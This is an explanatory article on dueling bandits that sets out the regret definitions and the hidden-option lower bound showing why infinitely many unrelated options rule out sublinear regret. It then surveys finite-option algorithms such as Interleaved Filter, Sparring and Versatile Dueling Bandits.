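# Why online learning from preferences needs structure in the set of options

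## What is online learning from preferences, and what is sublinear regret?

Online learning from preferences is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm, the learner, makes choices while it is still finding out which options are good. Its only feedback is that one option is better than another, and it never receives a score. Most of the literature calls this problem *dueling bandits*, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the classical bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines, plays one at a time and sees each payout. In the dueling version, the gambler plays two machines at once and learns only which of them did better. Technical papers call the options "arms" or "actions".

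### The duel

There is a set of options, finite or infinite, and a number of rounds T, the horizon. Each round goes as follows.

1. The learner picks two options, x and y, using the results of all earlier rounds. It may pick the same option twice.
2. The two options meet in a comparison, the duel, and one of them wins. The result is noisy: x wins with a certain probability, so the same pair can produce different winners on different occasions.
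3. The learner records the winner. It observes nothing else, and the next round begins.

The noise in one duel is independent of the noise in every other, and the winning probabilities stay the same over time.

The problem came out of web search. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted a search engine to improve its ranking rule by learning from its users' behaviour. People tend to click on the higher results whether or not these are relevant, so clicks are much more reliable for comparing two rankings than for scoring one. The engine merges the lists from two ranking rules into one page, and the clicks then indicate which list the user prefers. The ranking rules in that paper had continuous parameters, so there were infinitely many of them. Yue, Broder and colleagues treated a finite number K of options in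 *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, which appeared at a conference in 2009 and in a journal in 2012. Their example is an intranet search system at a new customer, which has to find the best of K built-in ranking functions.

Comparisons are useful because people have no natural scale for rating things like the taste of a dish or the appeal of a product. Yue and colleagues argue that people can still judge reliably which of two things is better. The direct evidence is narrower than this claim. In their survey *Advancements in Dueling Bandits*, Sui, Zoghi and colleagues call preferences "often more reliable than absolute feedback", but the work they cite for this is a validation of merged search results. The claim is plausible for food or medical treatment, but there is less evidence for it there.

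### Utility and the odds of winning

The usual model attaches to each option x a hidden number u(x), its utility, and lets the difference between two utilities fix the odds:

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \rho\big(u(x) - u(y)\big)$$

The function ρ is the link function. It increases with the utility difference z, equals 1/2 at zero, and satisfies ρ(−z) = 1 − ρ(z), so the probabilities that x and y win sum to one. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) uses the linear link, ρ(z) = (1 + z)/2, for utilities between 0 and 1. The logistic link, ρ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), gives the Bradley–Terry model. With a utility difference of 0.4, the better option wins with probability 0.70 under the linear link and about 0.60 under the logistic. With a difference of 1, it is certain to win under the linear link and wins with probability about 0.73 under the logistic.

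The formula depends only on differences in utility, so raising every utility by the same amount leaves the probabilities of winning each duel unchanged. A learner can therefore find out how good the options are relative to one another, but not in absolute terms.

The choice of link matters little when utility differences stay between −1 and 1. Over this range, Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* that the slope of the linear link is 1/2 everywhere and that of the logistic link is between about 0.20 and 0.25. A shortfall in utility is therefore the same as a shortfall in winning probability up to a constant factor, which does not affect the growth rates that the theory is mostly about. This equivalence fails with unbounded utilities, because the logistic curve flattens out and a huge difference becomes hard to tell from a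 large one.

The best option can be defined as a Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory for an option that beats or ties every other, meaning that it wins each duel with probability at least one half. (Some definitions require strictly more than one half, which rules out ties for first place.) If the utility function has a maximum, any option that attains it is a Condorcet winner. An infinite set may have no maximum. For example, if the utilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, every option loses to the next. Ailon and colleagues assume that a maximum exists, while Sharma and colleagues obtain one from a continuous utility on a closed and bounded set. If the preferences don't come from a utility function, they can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which can leave no Condorcet winner.

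One more quantity, the preference gap, measures how far a duel is from a coin toss:

$$\Delta(x,y) = P(x \text{ beats } y) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

It is positive if x is the better option, negative if y is, and never larger than 1/2 in size.

### Regret

Write x* for the best option, and x_t and y_t for the two options that the learner shows in round t. Regret is the sum of the best option's gaps against both:

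$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Delta(x^*, x_t) + \Delta(x^*, y_t)\big]$$

Take three options A, B and C with utilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Under the linear link, A beats B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.9, so the gaps above 1/2 are 0.2 and 0.4. Under the logistic link, they are about 0.10 and 0.19. Four duels then incur the following regret.

| Duel | Regret, linear link | Regret, logistic link |
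|---|---|---|
| B against C | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.10 + 0.19 = 0.29 |
| A against C | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.19 = 0.19 |
| A against B | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 |
| A against A | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.58 |

The regret from a duel does not depend on which option wins, and the learner never sees that regret. When B duels C, the result gives information about the gap between B and C, but the regret depends on how both compare with A, which was not in the duel. Sui and colleagues consider this mismatch between what the learner observes and the regret it incurs a major challenge of the dueling problem.

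The last duel, A against itself, adds no regret, but it also gives the learner no information because the outcome is a fair coin flip. A learner that shows A twice has stopped exploring. It should choose this duel only once it has good grounds to think that A is best, and it can get those grounds only from duels that add regret.

Yue and colleagues interpret regret as the share of users who would have preferred the best option to the ones shown. In the duel of B against C under the linear link, 70% of users would choose A over B and 90% would choose A over C, an average of 80%. The regret is 0.6, twice the 0.3 by which this average exceeds one half.

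Definitions of regret vary somewhat between papers. Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, divide the sum of the two gaps by two, which doesn't affect what follows. Ailon and colleagues define regret in utilities, as u(x*) minus the average utility of the pair. Under the linear link, this equals the sum of the two gaps, because the best option's gap against x is exactly half the utility difference. Weak regret is more lenient in a way that does matter here. It counts only the gap of the better option in the pair, so a learner can keep trying bad options without adding regret as long as it pairs them with the best one.

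### What "sublinear" means

Every learner loses something until it finds the best option, so we judge it by whether its average loss fades. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that R(T)/T, the average loss per duel, tends to zero as T grows. Regret of order √T, meaning at most a constant times √T, is sublinear. If the constant is 1, the total regret after 1,000,000 duels is at most 1,000, or 0.001 per duel. A learner that settles on B in the example above and shows it twice in every round keeps losing 0.4 per round, so its regret is not sublinear.

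| Growth of regret | Total at T = 10,000 | Per duel | Total at T = 1,000,000 | Per duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 9 | 0.0009 | 14 | 0.000014 |
| √T | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(3/4) | 1,000 | 0.1 | 31,623 | 0.032 |
| 0.4 T | 4,000 | 0.4 | 400,000 | 0.4 |

All rows but the last are sublinear.

The square root comes from sampling error. After a million duels between the same two options, the observed win rate still has a standard error of about 0.0005. If the true gap is about that size, the learner can easily mistake the worse option for the better one. Showing the worse option twice in each of a million rounds gives a regret of 2 × 0.0005 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, which is the square root of a million. The learner detects much larger gaps early, and much smaller ones add little regret even if it never detects them.

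A sublinear regret bound can still be useless in practice if its constant is large. Each gap is at most 1/2, so each duel adds at most 1 to the regret, and the regret after T duels is at most T for any learner. A bound of 1,000√T is smaller than T only when T is above one million, so it gives no information about shorter runs.

A guarantee of sublinear regret also requires a single learner to do well on every utility function that the assumptions allow, without being told which one is true. If the guarantee covered only one utility function, it would be trivial, because a learner that always shows that function's best option has no regret. The bound usually concerns expected regret, averaged over the noise in the duels and any random choices the learner makes, though some results hold with high probability instead. Bengs and colleagues distinguish two types of bound. Gap-dependent bounds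 typically grow like log T, but they depend on the gaps between the best option and its rivals, and a small gap makes them large. Gap-independent bounds typically grow like a root of T and hold however small the gaps are. They describe the worst case, which is where problems arise when the set of options is infinite.

### Links between duels and links between options

To do better than blind trial and error, the learner has to draw conclusions about options it has not tried. The assumptions that allow this fall into two groups, which are easy to confuse.

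Some assumptions link duels to each other. One is that all options share a common utility scale. Under the linear link, if A beats B with a gap of 0.2 and B beats C with a gap of 0.2, then A must beat C with a gap of 0.4, so no duel between A and C is necessary. Weaker conditions limit the gap between A and C without assuming a utility. An earlier version of the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) lists several of them. For options x, y and z in order of quality, strong stochastic transitivity requires the gap Δ(x,z) to be at least as large as both Δ(x,y) and Δ(y,z). The stochastic triangle inequality requires Δ(x,z) to be no larger than their sum. The logistic link satisfies both conditions in the example, with a gap of 0.19 for A against C and gaps of 0.10 for A against B and B against C.

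If we add a fourth option, D, that the learner has never shown, the learner can't infer D's rank from what it knows about A, B and C. D may be better than A or worse than C, and the preferences would be coherent either way. Transitivity and a common utility let the learner place D after a few duels, but they provide no information about D before the first one.

Other assumptions link options by requiring similar options to have similar utility. Suppose the options are the settings of a dial from 0 to 1, and the utilities of two settings never differ by more than the distance between the settings, which is the condition that Sharma and colleagues impose. If the learner finds from duels that setting 0.30 is 0.3 below setting 0.70 in utility, then every setting between 0.20 and 0.40 is at least 0.2 below setting 0.70. The learner can drop the whole interval, which contains infinitely many settings,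 after trying only one of them.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* that when the options' utilities are not linked, measuring one option permits no inference about any other. The learner then has to try each option at least once, and regret grows in proportion to the number of options. That number can be infinite once a suitable rule ties the utilities together. Ailon and colleagues similarly observe in passing that large sets of options typically come up where some underlying structure makes it possible to learn about one option by trying another.

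Papers use "independent" both for options whose utilities carry no information about each other ("independent arms") and for the noise in separate duels. The noise can be independent whether or not the options resemble one another, so "unrelated options" is the safer term for the first meaning.

When there are infinitely many options, whether a learner can guarantee sublinear regret depends on how the options are related. If they are unrelated, no learner can guarantee it, even if all the duels reflect a common utility, one option is clearly best, and the preferences contain no cycles.

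## Why does no learner succeed with infinitely many unrelated options?

A small example proves that no learner succeeds. In it, one of K options has a fixed utility Δ, where 0 < Δ ≤ 1, and all the others have utility 0. The learner may know all of this, including the value of Δ, but not which option is the good one. Papers on bandits often call this hidden-option case a needle in a haystack.

Under the linear link, the good option beats any other with probability (1 + Δ)/2, so its preference gap over each of them is Δ/2. A duel between two worthless options is a fair coin flip and adds Δ/2 + Δ/2 = Δ to the regret. A duel between the good option and a worthless one adds Δ/2, and a duel between the good option and itself adds nothing. A learner's regret over T duels is therefore at most ΔT.

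### Counting the options shown

The argument starts with a world without the good option, in which all K utilities are 0, so every duel is a coin flip. The learner follows its usual procedure, and after T duels it has shown at most 2T different options, because each duel shows two.

Now pick one of the K options at random, each with the same probability, and raise its utility to Δ. The learner's run stays exactly as it was until the first duel in which that option appears, since every earlier duel is still the same coin flip between equal options. If the option is not among the ones shown, the whole run stays as it was, and the learner loses Δ in every round. The chance that the option is among them is at most 2T/K. Hence

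$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\ge\; \Delta T\left(1 - \frac{2T}{K}\right)$$

where the expectation averages over the position of the good option as well as over the noise.

With a million options and 10,000 duels, the learner shows at most 20,000 options, or 2% of the set, so its expected regret is at least 98% of the maximum. For Δ = 0.4, the regret is at least 3,920 out of a possible 4,000. The table gives the bound for other values of K, with T = 10,000.

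| Options (K) | Share shown, at most | Expected regret, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 50% | 50% of ΔT |
| 100,000 | 20% | 80% of ΔT |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 98% of ΔT |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.002% | 99.998% of ΔT |

The bound slightly understates the learner's loss, because it counts a learner that finds the good option in the last round as having lost nothing in earlier rounds. By round t the learner has shown at most 2t options, so it loses Δ in that round with probability at least 1 − 2t/K. Summed over all rounds, the expected loss is at least ΔT(1 − (T + 1)/K), which is about 99% of the maximum for a million options.

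The learner fails because it hardly ever comes across the good option, not because the duels are noisy. With Δ = 1, the good option wins every duel against a worthless one, and a learner that came across it would recognise it quickly. Even then, the bound is the same share of the maximum as for any other Δ.

A duel between two worthless options gives the learner some information about those two. The loser is less likely to be the good option, and if Δ = 1 it certainly isn't. But this raises every unshown option's chance of being the good one by the same factor, so the learner has no reason to try one of them before another.

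The bound so far is an average over the K possible positions of the good option. At least one position must give regret at least as high as the average, so the bound also holds for the worst case. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) presents this as the general way to prove that no bandit algorithm can get its regret below a certain level. The proof constructs a family of problems and shows that any algorithm does badly on average over the family. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) uses this construction for numerical rewards and a different measure of loss. It gives one option a positive mean and all the others mean zero, then averages over the position of the good one.

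### From a million options to infinitely many

For any horizon T, we can choose K large enough to bring the lower bound as close as we like to the maximum regret, ΔT. If K = T², the expected regret is at least Δ(T − 2). For 10,000 duels, this means 100 million options and an expected regret of at least 9,998Δ out of a possible 10,000Δ.

An infinite set contains finite subsets of every size, so we can hide the good option in as large a subset as we like. For any learner and any number of duels T, some choice of the good option then brings the expected regret as close to ΔT as we want. The learner's worst-case average regret per duel is therefore Δ, however many duels it plays. Sublinear regret would require this average to tend to zero, so no learner can guarantee sublinear regret on an infinite set of unrelated options.

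The calculation is even shorter for a continuous range of options, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, with the position of the good one drawn uniformly at random. After T duels the learner has shown at most 2T points. A finite set of points has total length zero, so the probability that it contains the good option is zero, and the expected regret is exactly ΔT. These options have an order and distances between them, but neither helps the learner, because the assumptions don't link the utilities of nearby options. For example, setting 0.500 may be worthless even if setting 0.501 is excellent.

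The same difficulty arises with numerical rewards, which is why work on continuous options assumes something about the shape of the payoffs. *X-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and colleagues, 2010) justifies its assumption on the ground that, with uncountably many options and no assumption about the payoff function, no single strategy achieves sublinear regret on every problem.

### Why a common utility and transitivity do not help

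The preferences in the hidden-option case are orderly. A single utility function determines all the odds, the good option is a Condorcet winner, and both strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality hold. Let G be the good option and A and B two of the worthless ones. G has a gap of Δ/2 over each, and A has a gap of 0 over B. The gap of G over B is therefore at least the larger of the other two gaps, as transitivity requires, and at most their sum, as the triangle inequality requires.

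The worthless options are tied, while much of the literature assumes a strict total order, in which one option of every pair is better. The argument also works without ties. We number the options from 1 to K and give option i the utility εi/K, where ε is much smaller than Δ. We then pick one option at random and raise its utility to Δ. No two options are now tied, and the learner may even know all the original utilities, and so the complete original ranking. A duel between two unraised options has the same odds whichever option was raised, so the counting argument works as before. In the bound, Δ − ε replaces Δ because the other options are now worth up to ε.

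Transitivity and a common utility link the outcomes of different duels, but they do not link tried options to untried ones. A million options form almost 500 billion pairs, so these assumptions can save the learner many duels, but only between options it has already shown. All K positions of the good option are equally compatible with a common utility, a total order and transitivity.

Results for finitely many options are consistent with this. In their survey of dueling bandits, Sui and colleagues report a regret bound for learners that can assume a total order, strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. The bound is proportional to K log T divided by the smallest gap between the best option and a rival, where K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds, and it matches the known lower bound. Even with all three assumptions, the bound still grows in proportion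 to the number of options.

Sui, Yue and Burdick (2017), in *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces*, make the same three assumptions and still call it "hopeless to achieve low regret" when there are more options than duels and the learner does not use structure among the options. Their options were about 43 million settings of an electrode array implanted over the spinal cord of paralysed patients. Patients tried to stand under different settings while clinicians compared the attempts. In 1,000 comparisons, a learner can try at most 2,000 settings, or about one in 21,500. If the settings were unrelated and only one of them worked, the learner's expected regret would be more than 99.99% of the maximum. The paper assumes instead that settings with similar electric fields have similar effects, so comparing two settings also gives evidence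 about others that resemble them.

Chen and Frazier (2016), in *Dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*, also assume a total order, but one determined by observable features of the options. These features let a learner use a duel between one pair of options to infer the preference within another pair. A total order that the learner can discover only through duels does not allow this inference.

### From rewards to duels

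The hidden option is just as hard to find with numerical rewards. Sharma and colleagues compare the two problems more generally, for the linear link, using a reduction, which is a recipe that turns any learner for duels into a learner for rewards. Suppose that each pull of option x pays 1 with probability μ(x) and 0 otherwise. The recipe works as follows.

1. The duel learner asks for a duel between x and y.
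2. The reward learner pulls x once and y once.
3. The option with the larger reward wins. If the rewards are equal, a fair coin decides.
4. The duel learner receives the name of the winner and nothing else, and then chooses its next pair.

We can check that these artificial duels have the right odds. Option x wins outright if it pays 1 and y pays 0, which has probability μ(x)(1 − μ(y)). The rewards are equal with probability μ(x)μ(y) + (1 − μ(x))(1 − μ(y)), and x wins half of those cases. Altogether,

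$$\mu(x)\big(1-\mu(y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mu(x)\mu(y) + \big(1-\mu(x)\big)\big(1-\mu(y)\big)\Big] = \frac{1 + \mu(x) - \mu(y)}{2}$$

because the terms in μ(x)μ(y) cancel. This is the linear link with μ as the utility. With means of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, x wins outright with probability 0.45 and the rewards are equal with probability 0.50, so x wins with probability 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The duel learner has no way to tell the simulation from real duels, and it behaves exactly as it would with them.

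The regrets also match, up to a factor of two. For rewards, regret is the best mean minus the mean of the option pulled, summed over all pulls. The two pulls in a round add (μ(x\*) − μ(x)) + (μ(x\*) − μ(y)). The duel adds half as much, because under the linear link each preference gap is half the difference in utility. Over T duels, which take 2T pulls, the reward learner's regret is therefore exactly twice the duel learner's.

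It follows that duels are at least as hard as rewards. If some learner could guarantee a regret of √T from T duels, the recipe would turn it into a reward learner with a regret of at most 2√T from 2T pulls. So if no reward learner can do that well on some class of problems, no duel learner can either. The converse does not follow from this argument, because the reward learner receives two numbers and passes on only which was larger. To show that duels are not much harder than rewards, one has to build duel learners out of reward learners, as Ailon and colleagues did.

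Lower bounds for rewards carry over to duels in this way, including some that the counting argument cannot give. When K is no larger than 2T, the learner has enough duels to show every option, and the counting bound is zero or negative. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) covers that range with a less extreme version of the hidden-option case. All K options give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one whose probability is higher by √(K/n), where n is the number of pulls. The learner can try every option but has trouble telling the good one from the rest, and its regret is of order √(nK). With n = 2T, the reduction gives a lower bound of order √(KT) for duels. If K grows in proportion to T, this bound is linear in T, which proves the impossibility a second way.

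The reduction is exact only for the linear link, but the counting argument works with any link, because a duel between options of equal utility is always a fair coin flip. The link only changes how much regret a bad duel adds. With Δ = 1, a duel between two worthless options adds 1 under the linear link and about 0.46 under the logistic link, so the bound for the logistic link becomes 0.46T(1 − 2T/K). The argument also holds for weak regret, which counts only the better option of each pair. A duel between two worthless options still adds Δ/2 to weak regret, so weak regret is at least half the original bound.

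### What exactly the argument proves

For every learner, every horizon T and every number below ΔT, there is a position of the good option at which the learner's expected regret after T duels exceeds that number. The position may depend on the learner and the horizon. Therefore, no learner can guarantee a single sublinear regret bound that holds for all positions.

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) calls such a bound uniform and distinguishes it from bounds that hold for each problem individually. An individual bound allows the learner to take longer on some problems than on others, with no upper limit that covers all problems. A learner can achieve this weaker aim exactly when the options fit into a numbered list, which it can work through one by one. The whole numbers fit into such a list, but the points of an interval do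 not.

The argument also doesn't show that a learner must do badly on any particular problem. A learner that always compares option 17 with itself has no regret if option 17 is the good one. More generally, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that an algorithm with high worst-case regret may still have low regret on many or even most other problems.

The loss is a fixed fraction of T only because Δ stays fixed while T grows. If an assumption kept the advantage of any hidden option below 1/√T, a learner would lose at most √T by missing it, and that loss would shrink to zero as a fraction of T.

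The proof also requires the good option to be rare. If each option's quality is drawn at random and good draws are common enough, a learner can expect to find an option close to the best by trying a moderate number of them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) cites a result by Berry and colleagues, who obtained regret of order √T for infinitely many options in a model of this kind with numerical rewards.

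However, the result applies under any assumptions that leave the hidden-option case possible for every K. Continuity of the utility function is an example. It excludes a single good point surrounded by worthless ones, but it allows an arbitrarily narrow spike. Bubeck and colleagues note, for learning from rewards, that continuity alone gives no sublinear uniform bound once the space has room for infinitely many separate balls, each of which could contain the spike.

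### Cleverer search, randomisation and larger rounds

The bound holds even for a learner that has unlimited memory and computing power and bases every choice on the whole history of results. Until the learner tries the good option, those results are coin flips whose odds don't depend on which of the untried options is the good one, so they don't help it choose among them. A knockout tournament is no faster, because every option has to enter it. The learner would do much better if it could test whether the good option lies in a given half of the set, since twenty such tests are enough to find one option among a million. But a duel compares only two options, so it can't test half the set unless the options are related.

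Learning remains impossible even when exploration carries no penalty, so the conflict between exploring and exploiting is not the cause. In many applications, the learner can test options without penalty and is judged only on its final recommendation. After T duels between K unrelated options, it names the right one with probability at most (2T + 1)/K, where the extra 1 allows for a guess at an option it never showed. With a million options and 10,000 duels, this is about 2%. Bubeck and colleagues studied this setting with numerical rewards and proved that, for a given family of problems, some learner's expected shortfall in its final recommendation tends to zero on every problem if and only if some learner has sublinear regret on every problem. To turn the first kind of learner into the second, they alternate single rounds of exploration with ever longer stretches in which the learner uses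 its current recommendation.

Randomisation protects a learner from an opponent who knows the order in which it will try the options. If the learner always starts with options 1 to 20,000, the opponent can hide the good option elsewhere, and the learner won't reach it in 10,000 duels. Shuffling the options first gives every position the same chance of being reached, but with a million options that chance is still at most 2%. More generally, a randomised learner is one that picks a deterministic procedure at random before it starts. The bound holds for each of these procedures, so it also holds for their average.

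When the options are the points of an interval, an opponent can defeat the learner by putting the good option at a fixed position, even without being able to predict the learner's random draws. Bubeck and colleagues prove a more general version by considering a learner whose every reward is zero. The points that this learner shows with positive probability in any one round can be put in a numbered list, and so can all such points across all rounds. An interval contains more points than any numbered list can hold, so some are left over. If the good option is one of those, then with probability one the learner never shows it.

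Finally, the learner could show more than two options in a round. Sui and colleagues analyse this as the multi-dueling problem, in which the learner shows m options at a time and learns the results of some or all of the duels among them. Their regret adds up the gaps of all m options, so a round with only worthless options costs mΔ/2. The learner shows at most mT options in T rounds, and the same count gives

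$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\ge\; \frac{m\Delta T}{2}\left(1 - \frac{mT}{K}\right)$$

The count depends only on which options the learner has shown, not on whether it sees every pairwise result or only the overall winner. With ten options per round, a million options and 10,000 rounds, the learner still loses at least 90% of the maximum, which is five times as high as with two options per round. With a hundred per round, it could show every option once in 10,000 rounds, and the bound drops to zero. Showing more options per round can therefore make up for a large but finite set. In an infinite set, a learner that shows a fixed number m of options per round leaves infinitely many unseen however many rounds it plays, and its worst-case loss per round remains mΔ/2.

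## What does a finite set of options buy, and at what price?

With K options and far more than K duels, the learner can show every option often enough to rule out the bad ones. It still has to test each option, so its regret grows with K.

### The cost of ruling out one option

Suppose the best option has a gap of Δ over some rival. After n duels between them, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the true winning probability within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed win rate, except with probability δ. Once that margin is below Δ/2, the whole range lies on one side of one half, and the learner can drop the rival. This takes about

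$$n = \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

duels. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain why δ = 1/T is small enough. A wrong decision costs at most 1 per duel for at most T duels, so an error probability of 1/T adds at most 1 to the expected regret.

In a run of a million duels, a gap of 0.1 takes about 2,900 duels to detect, and a gap of 0.01 takes about 290,000. Each of these duels adds the gap, Δ, to the regret, so the totals are about 290 and 2,900. Over T duels, the regret from ruling out one option is therefore of order log T/Δ, and for K options it is of order K log T/Δ.

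This calculation pairs every rival with the best option, which the learner can't do at the start because it doesn't know which option is best. A good algorithm has to avoid spending too long on duels between two bad options.

### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues gave an early solution, Interleaved Filter, which assumes that the options have a total order and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality.

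1. Pick one option as the incumbent.
2. Let the incumbent duel each remaining option in turn, and keep a win rate and a margin of error for each pair.
3. If the incumbent is clearly better than an option, drop that option.
4. If an option is clearly better than the incumbent, drop the incumbent and put that option in its place.
5. When only one option is left, show it against itself for the remaining rounds.

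In the earlier example, options A, B and C have utilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with the linear link and 10,000 duels. By the formula above, a gap of 0.2 takes about 500 duels to detect and a gap of 0.4 about 125, ignoring the slightly wider margins needed because the algorithm checks after every duel. If B is the first incumbent, it meets A and C about 500 times each. Each duel with A adds 0.2 to the regret and each duel with C adds 0.6, for a total of about 400. If C is the first incumbent, A replaces it after about 125 duels and then needs about 500 more to rule out B. The total regret is then only about 225, because a very bad incumbent is replaced quickly.

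The general case works the same way. An incumbent stops meeting an option once their duels establish which is better or the best option replaces the incumbent. The number of duels between them is therefore of order log T divided by the square of the larger of two gaps, the best option's gap over the incumbent and the gap between the incumbent and its opponent. By transitivity and the triangle inequality, each duel adds at most three times that larger gap to the regret, so the whole series adds at most order log T/Δ, where Δ is now the gap between the best option and its closest rival. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report a total expected regret of order K log T/Δ.

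### Using ordinary bandit algorithms

The reduction in the previous section turned a duel learner into a reward learner. Ailon and colleagues did the reverse and built duel learners out of bandit algorithms for numerical rewards. A win can count as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0, though an option's average reward then depends on its opponents as well as its own utility. This does no harm if the opponents always come from the same distribution. Under the linear link, if their average utility is ū, option y wins with probability (1 + u(y) − ū)/2. The opponents then shift every option's average reward by the same amount, so the option with the highest utility still has the highest average reward.

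The first of the three reductions, Doubler, divides the rounds into stretches, each twice as long as the one before. A bandit algorithm chooses the right-hand option and restarts at the beginning of each stretch. The left-hand option is drawn at random from the options that the algorithm chose in the previous stretch, so its distribution stays fixed within a stretch. If the bandit algorithm's regret grows like √T, Doubler's does too, but if it grows like log T, Doubler's bound has an extra factor of log T. The method works with any set of options, finite or infinite, that the bandit algorithm can handle.

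MultiSBM is for finite sets without structure. It runs K copies of a bandit algorithm, one for each possible left-hand option, so each copy always compares options with the same left-hand option. The right-hand option of one round becomes the left-hand option of the next. As the copies choose the best option more often, it also becomes the usual left-hand option. Almost all the regret then comes from one copy, so the total is less than K times the regret of a single copy. With the standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB), which plays the option with the highest average reward after adding a margin for uncertainty, the regret for large enough T is comparable to that of UCB with numerical rewards.

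However, "large enough" can be very large. The comparison requires ln ln T to exceed (ln K)/3, or equivalently ln T > K^(1/3). That takes about 22,000 duels for a thousand options, but more than 10^43 for a million. The algorithm may do well much earlier, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

In Sparring, two bandit algorithms play against each other, one choosing the left-hand option and the other the right-hand one. The algorithm whose option wins receives 1 and the other receives 0. Sparring did best in the simulations that Ailon and colleagues ran with six options, but they could not prove a bound for fixed utilities. Each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing as it learns, and the researchers could not rule out that the two algorithms get stuck on a bad pair of options.

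Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, solved this by choosing a bandit algorithm whose guarantee also covers rewards that change arbitrarily from round to round. A changing opponent is then no obstacle, and the rest is bookkeeping. One of the two sides loses each duel, so their losses add up to exactly 1 per round. Suppose instead that each side had shown some fixed option k against the same opponent. Their expected losses would then have added up to

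$$P(x \text{ beats } k) + P(y \text{ beats } k) = 1 - \big[\Delta(k,x) + \Delta(k,y)\big]$$

The difference between the two totals is Δ(k,x) + Δ(k,y), which is the regret of the duel if k is the best option. The regret from the duels is therefore the sum of the two algorithms' regrets. This calculation doesn't use a utility function, a link or transitivity.

### Two bounds and how to read them

Saha and Gaillard prove two bounds for the same algorithm. They divide regret by two, so the figures here are twice theirs.

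For any preferences, the expected regret against any fixed option is at most 8√(KT) + 2. If the preferences stay fixed and there is a Condorcet winner, the regret is also at most about the sum of 8 log T/Δ_i over all the other options i, plus smaller terms, where Δ_i is the winner's gap over option i. Earlier algorithms that assumed only a Condorcet winner had bounds with a factor of K² or 1/Δ².

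The √(KT) bound holds however small the gaps are, while the bound based on the sum of log T/Δ_i is lower when the gaps are large. With ten options and a million duels, ignoring constants, √(KT) is about 3,160. If all nine gaps are 0.1, the sum is about 1,240, well below √(KT). If they are all 0.01, the sum is about 12,400, and √(KT) is the more useful bound.

Neither bound can be improved by more than a constant factor. The reduction in the previous section carries the lower bound of order √(KT) over from numerical rewards to preferences. For fixed gaps, Saha and Gaillard cite a known lower bound of order log T/Δ_i, summed over the other options, for learners that keep their regret small on every such problem.

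### When K is too large for T

Dividing √(KT) by T gives an average loss per duel of √(K/T), so what matters is the number of options relative to the number of duels. For a million duels:

| Options (K) | Average showings per option | √(KT)/T | Proven bound per duel, 8√(K/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200,000 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 25 |

No duel can add more than 1 to the regret, so the bound in the last row guarantees nothing. With ten million options, the learner can show at most a fifth of them, and in the hidden-option case its regret is at least 80% of the maximum. In the middle row, each option appears 200 times on average, but the proven bound of 0.8 per duel is only slightly below the trivial bound of 1.

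The proven bound beats the trivial one only if the number of duels, T, is more than about 64 times the number of options, K. To bring √(K/T) down to 0.01, the learner needs 10,000 duels per option, so ten times as many options require ten times as many duels. For any fixed K, regret is sublinear, because T eventually becomes large enough. In practice, though, a finite set of options helps only if K is well below T.

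Recent work has not removed this dependence on K. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) extends both kinds of bound to rounds with more than two options, and the worst case is again of order √(KT). Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, find the Condorcet winner with a number of duels proportional to K. They arrange the options in a fixed binary tree and start with one as champion. Knockout tournaments among blocks of 1, 2, 4 and more options then supply its challengers. Only the tests that involve the Condorcet winner need to be correct, so cycles among the other options don't matter.

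With the same method, the expected total weak regret over an unlimited number of rounds is proportional to K, where weak regret is 1 for every round that doesn't include the winner. A 2025 algorithm by Ma and colleagues also combined the two goals, but its bounds were proportional to K log K and it assumed a total order. Wang and Ding also prove that, in the worst case, the number of duels needed to identify the winner must grow in proportion to K.

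The basic method runs each test until one option is clearly better, which can take very long when two bad options are nearly equal. In the hidden-option case the worthless options are exactly tied, so the guarantee doesn't apply. If the learner knows a lower bound g on the winner's gaps, it can end every test after about ln(4/δ)/(2g²) duels. For Δ = 0.4, the good option's gap under the linear link is 0.2, so a test with an error probability of δ = 1% takes at most 75 duels.

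### Preferences that run in a circle

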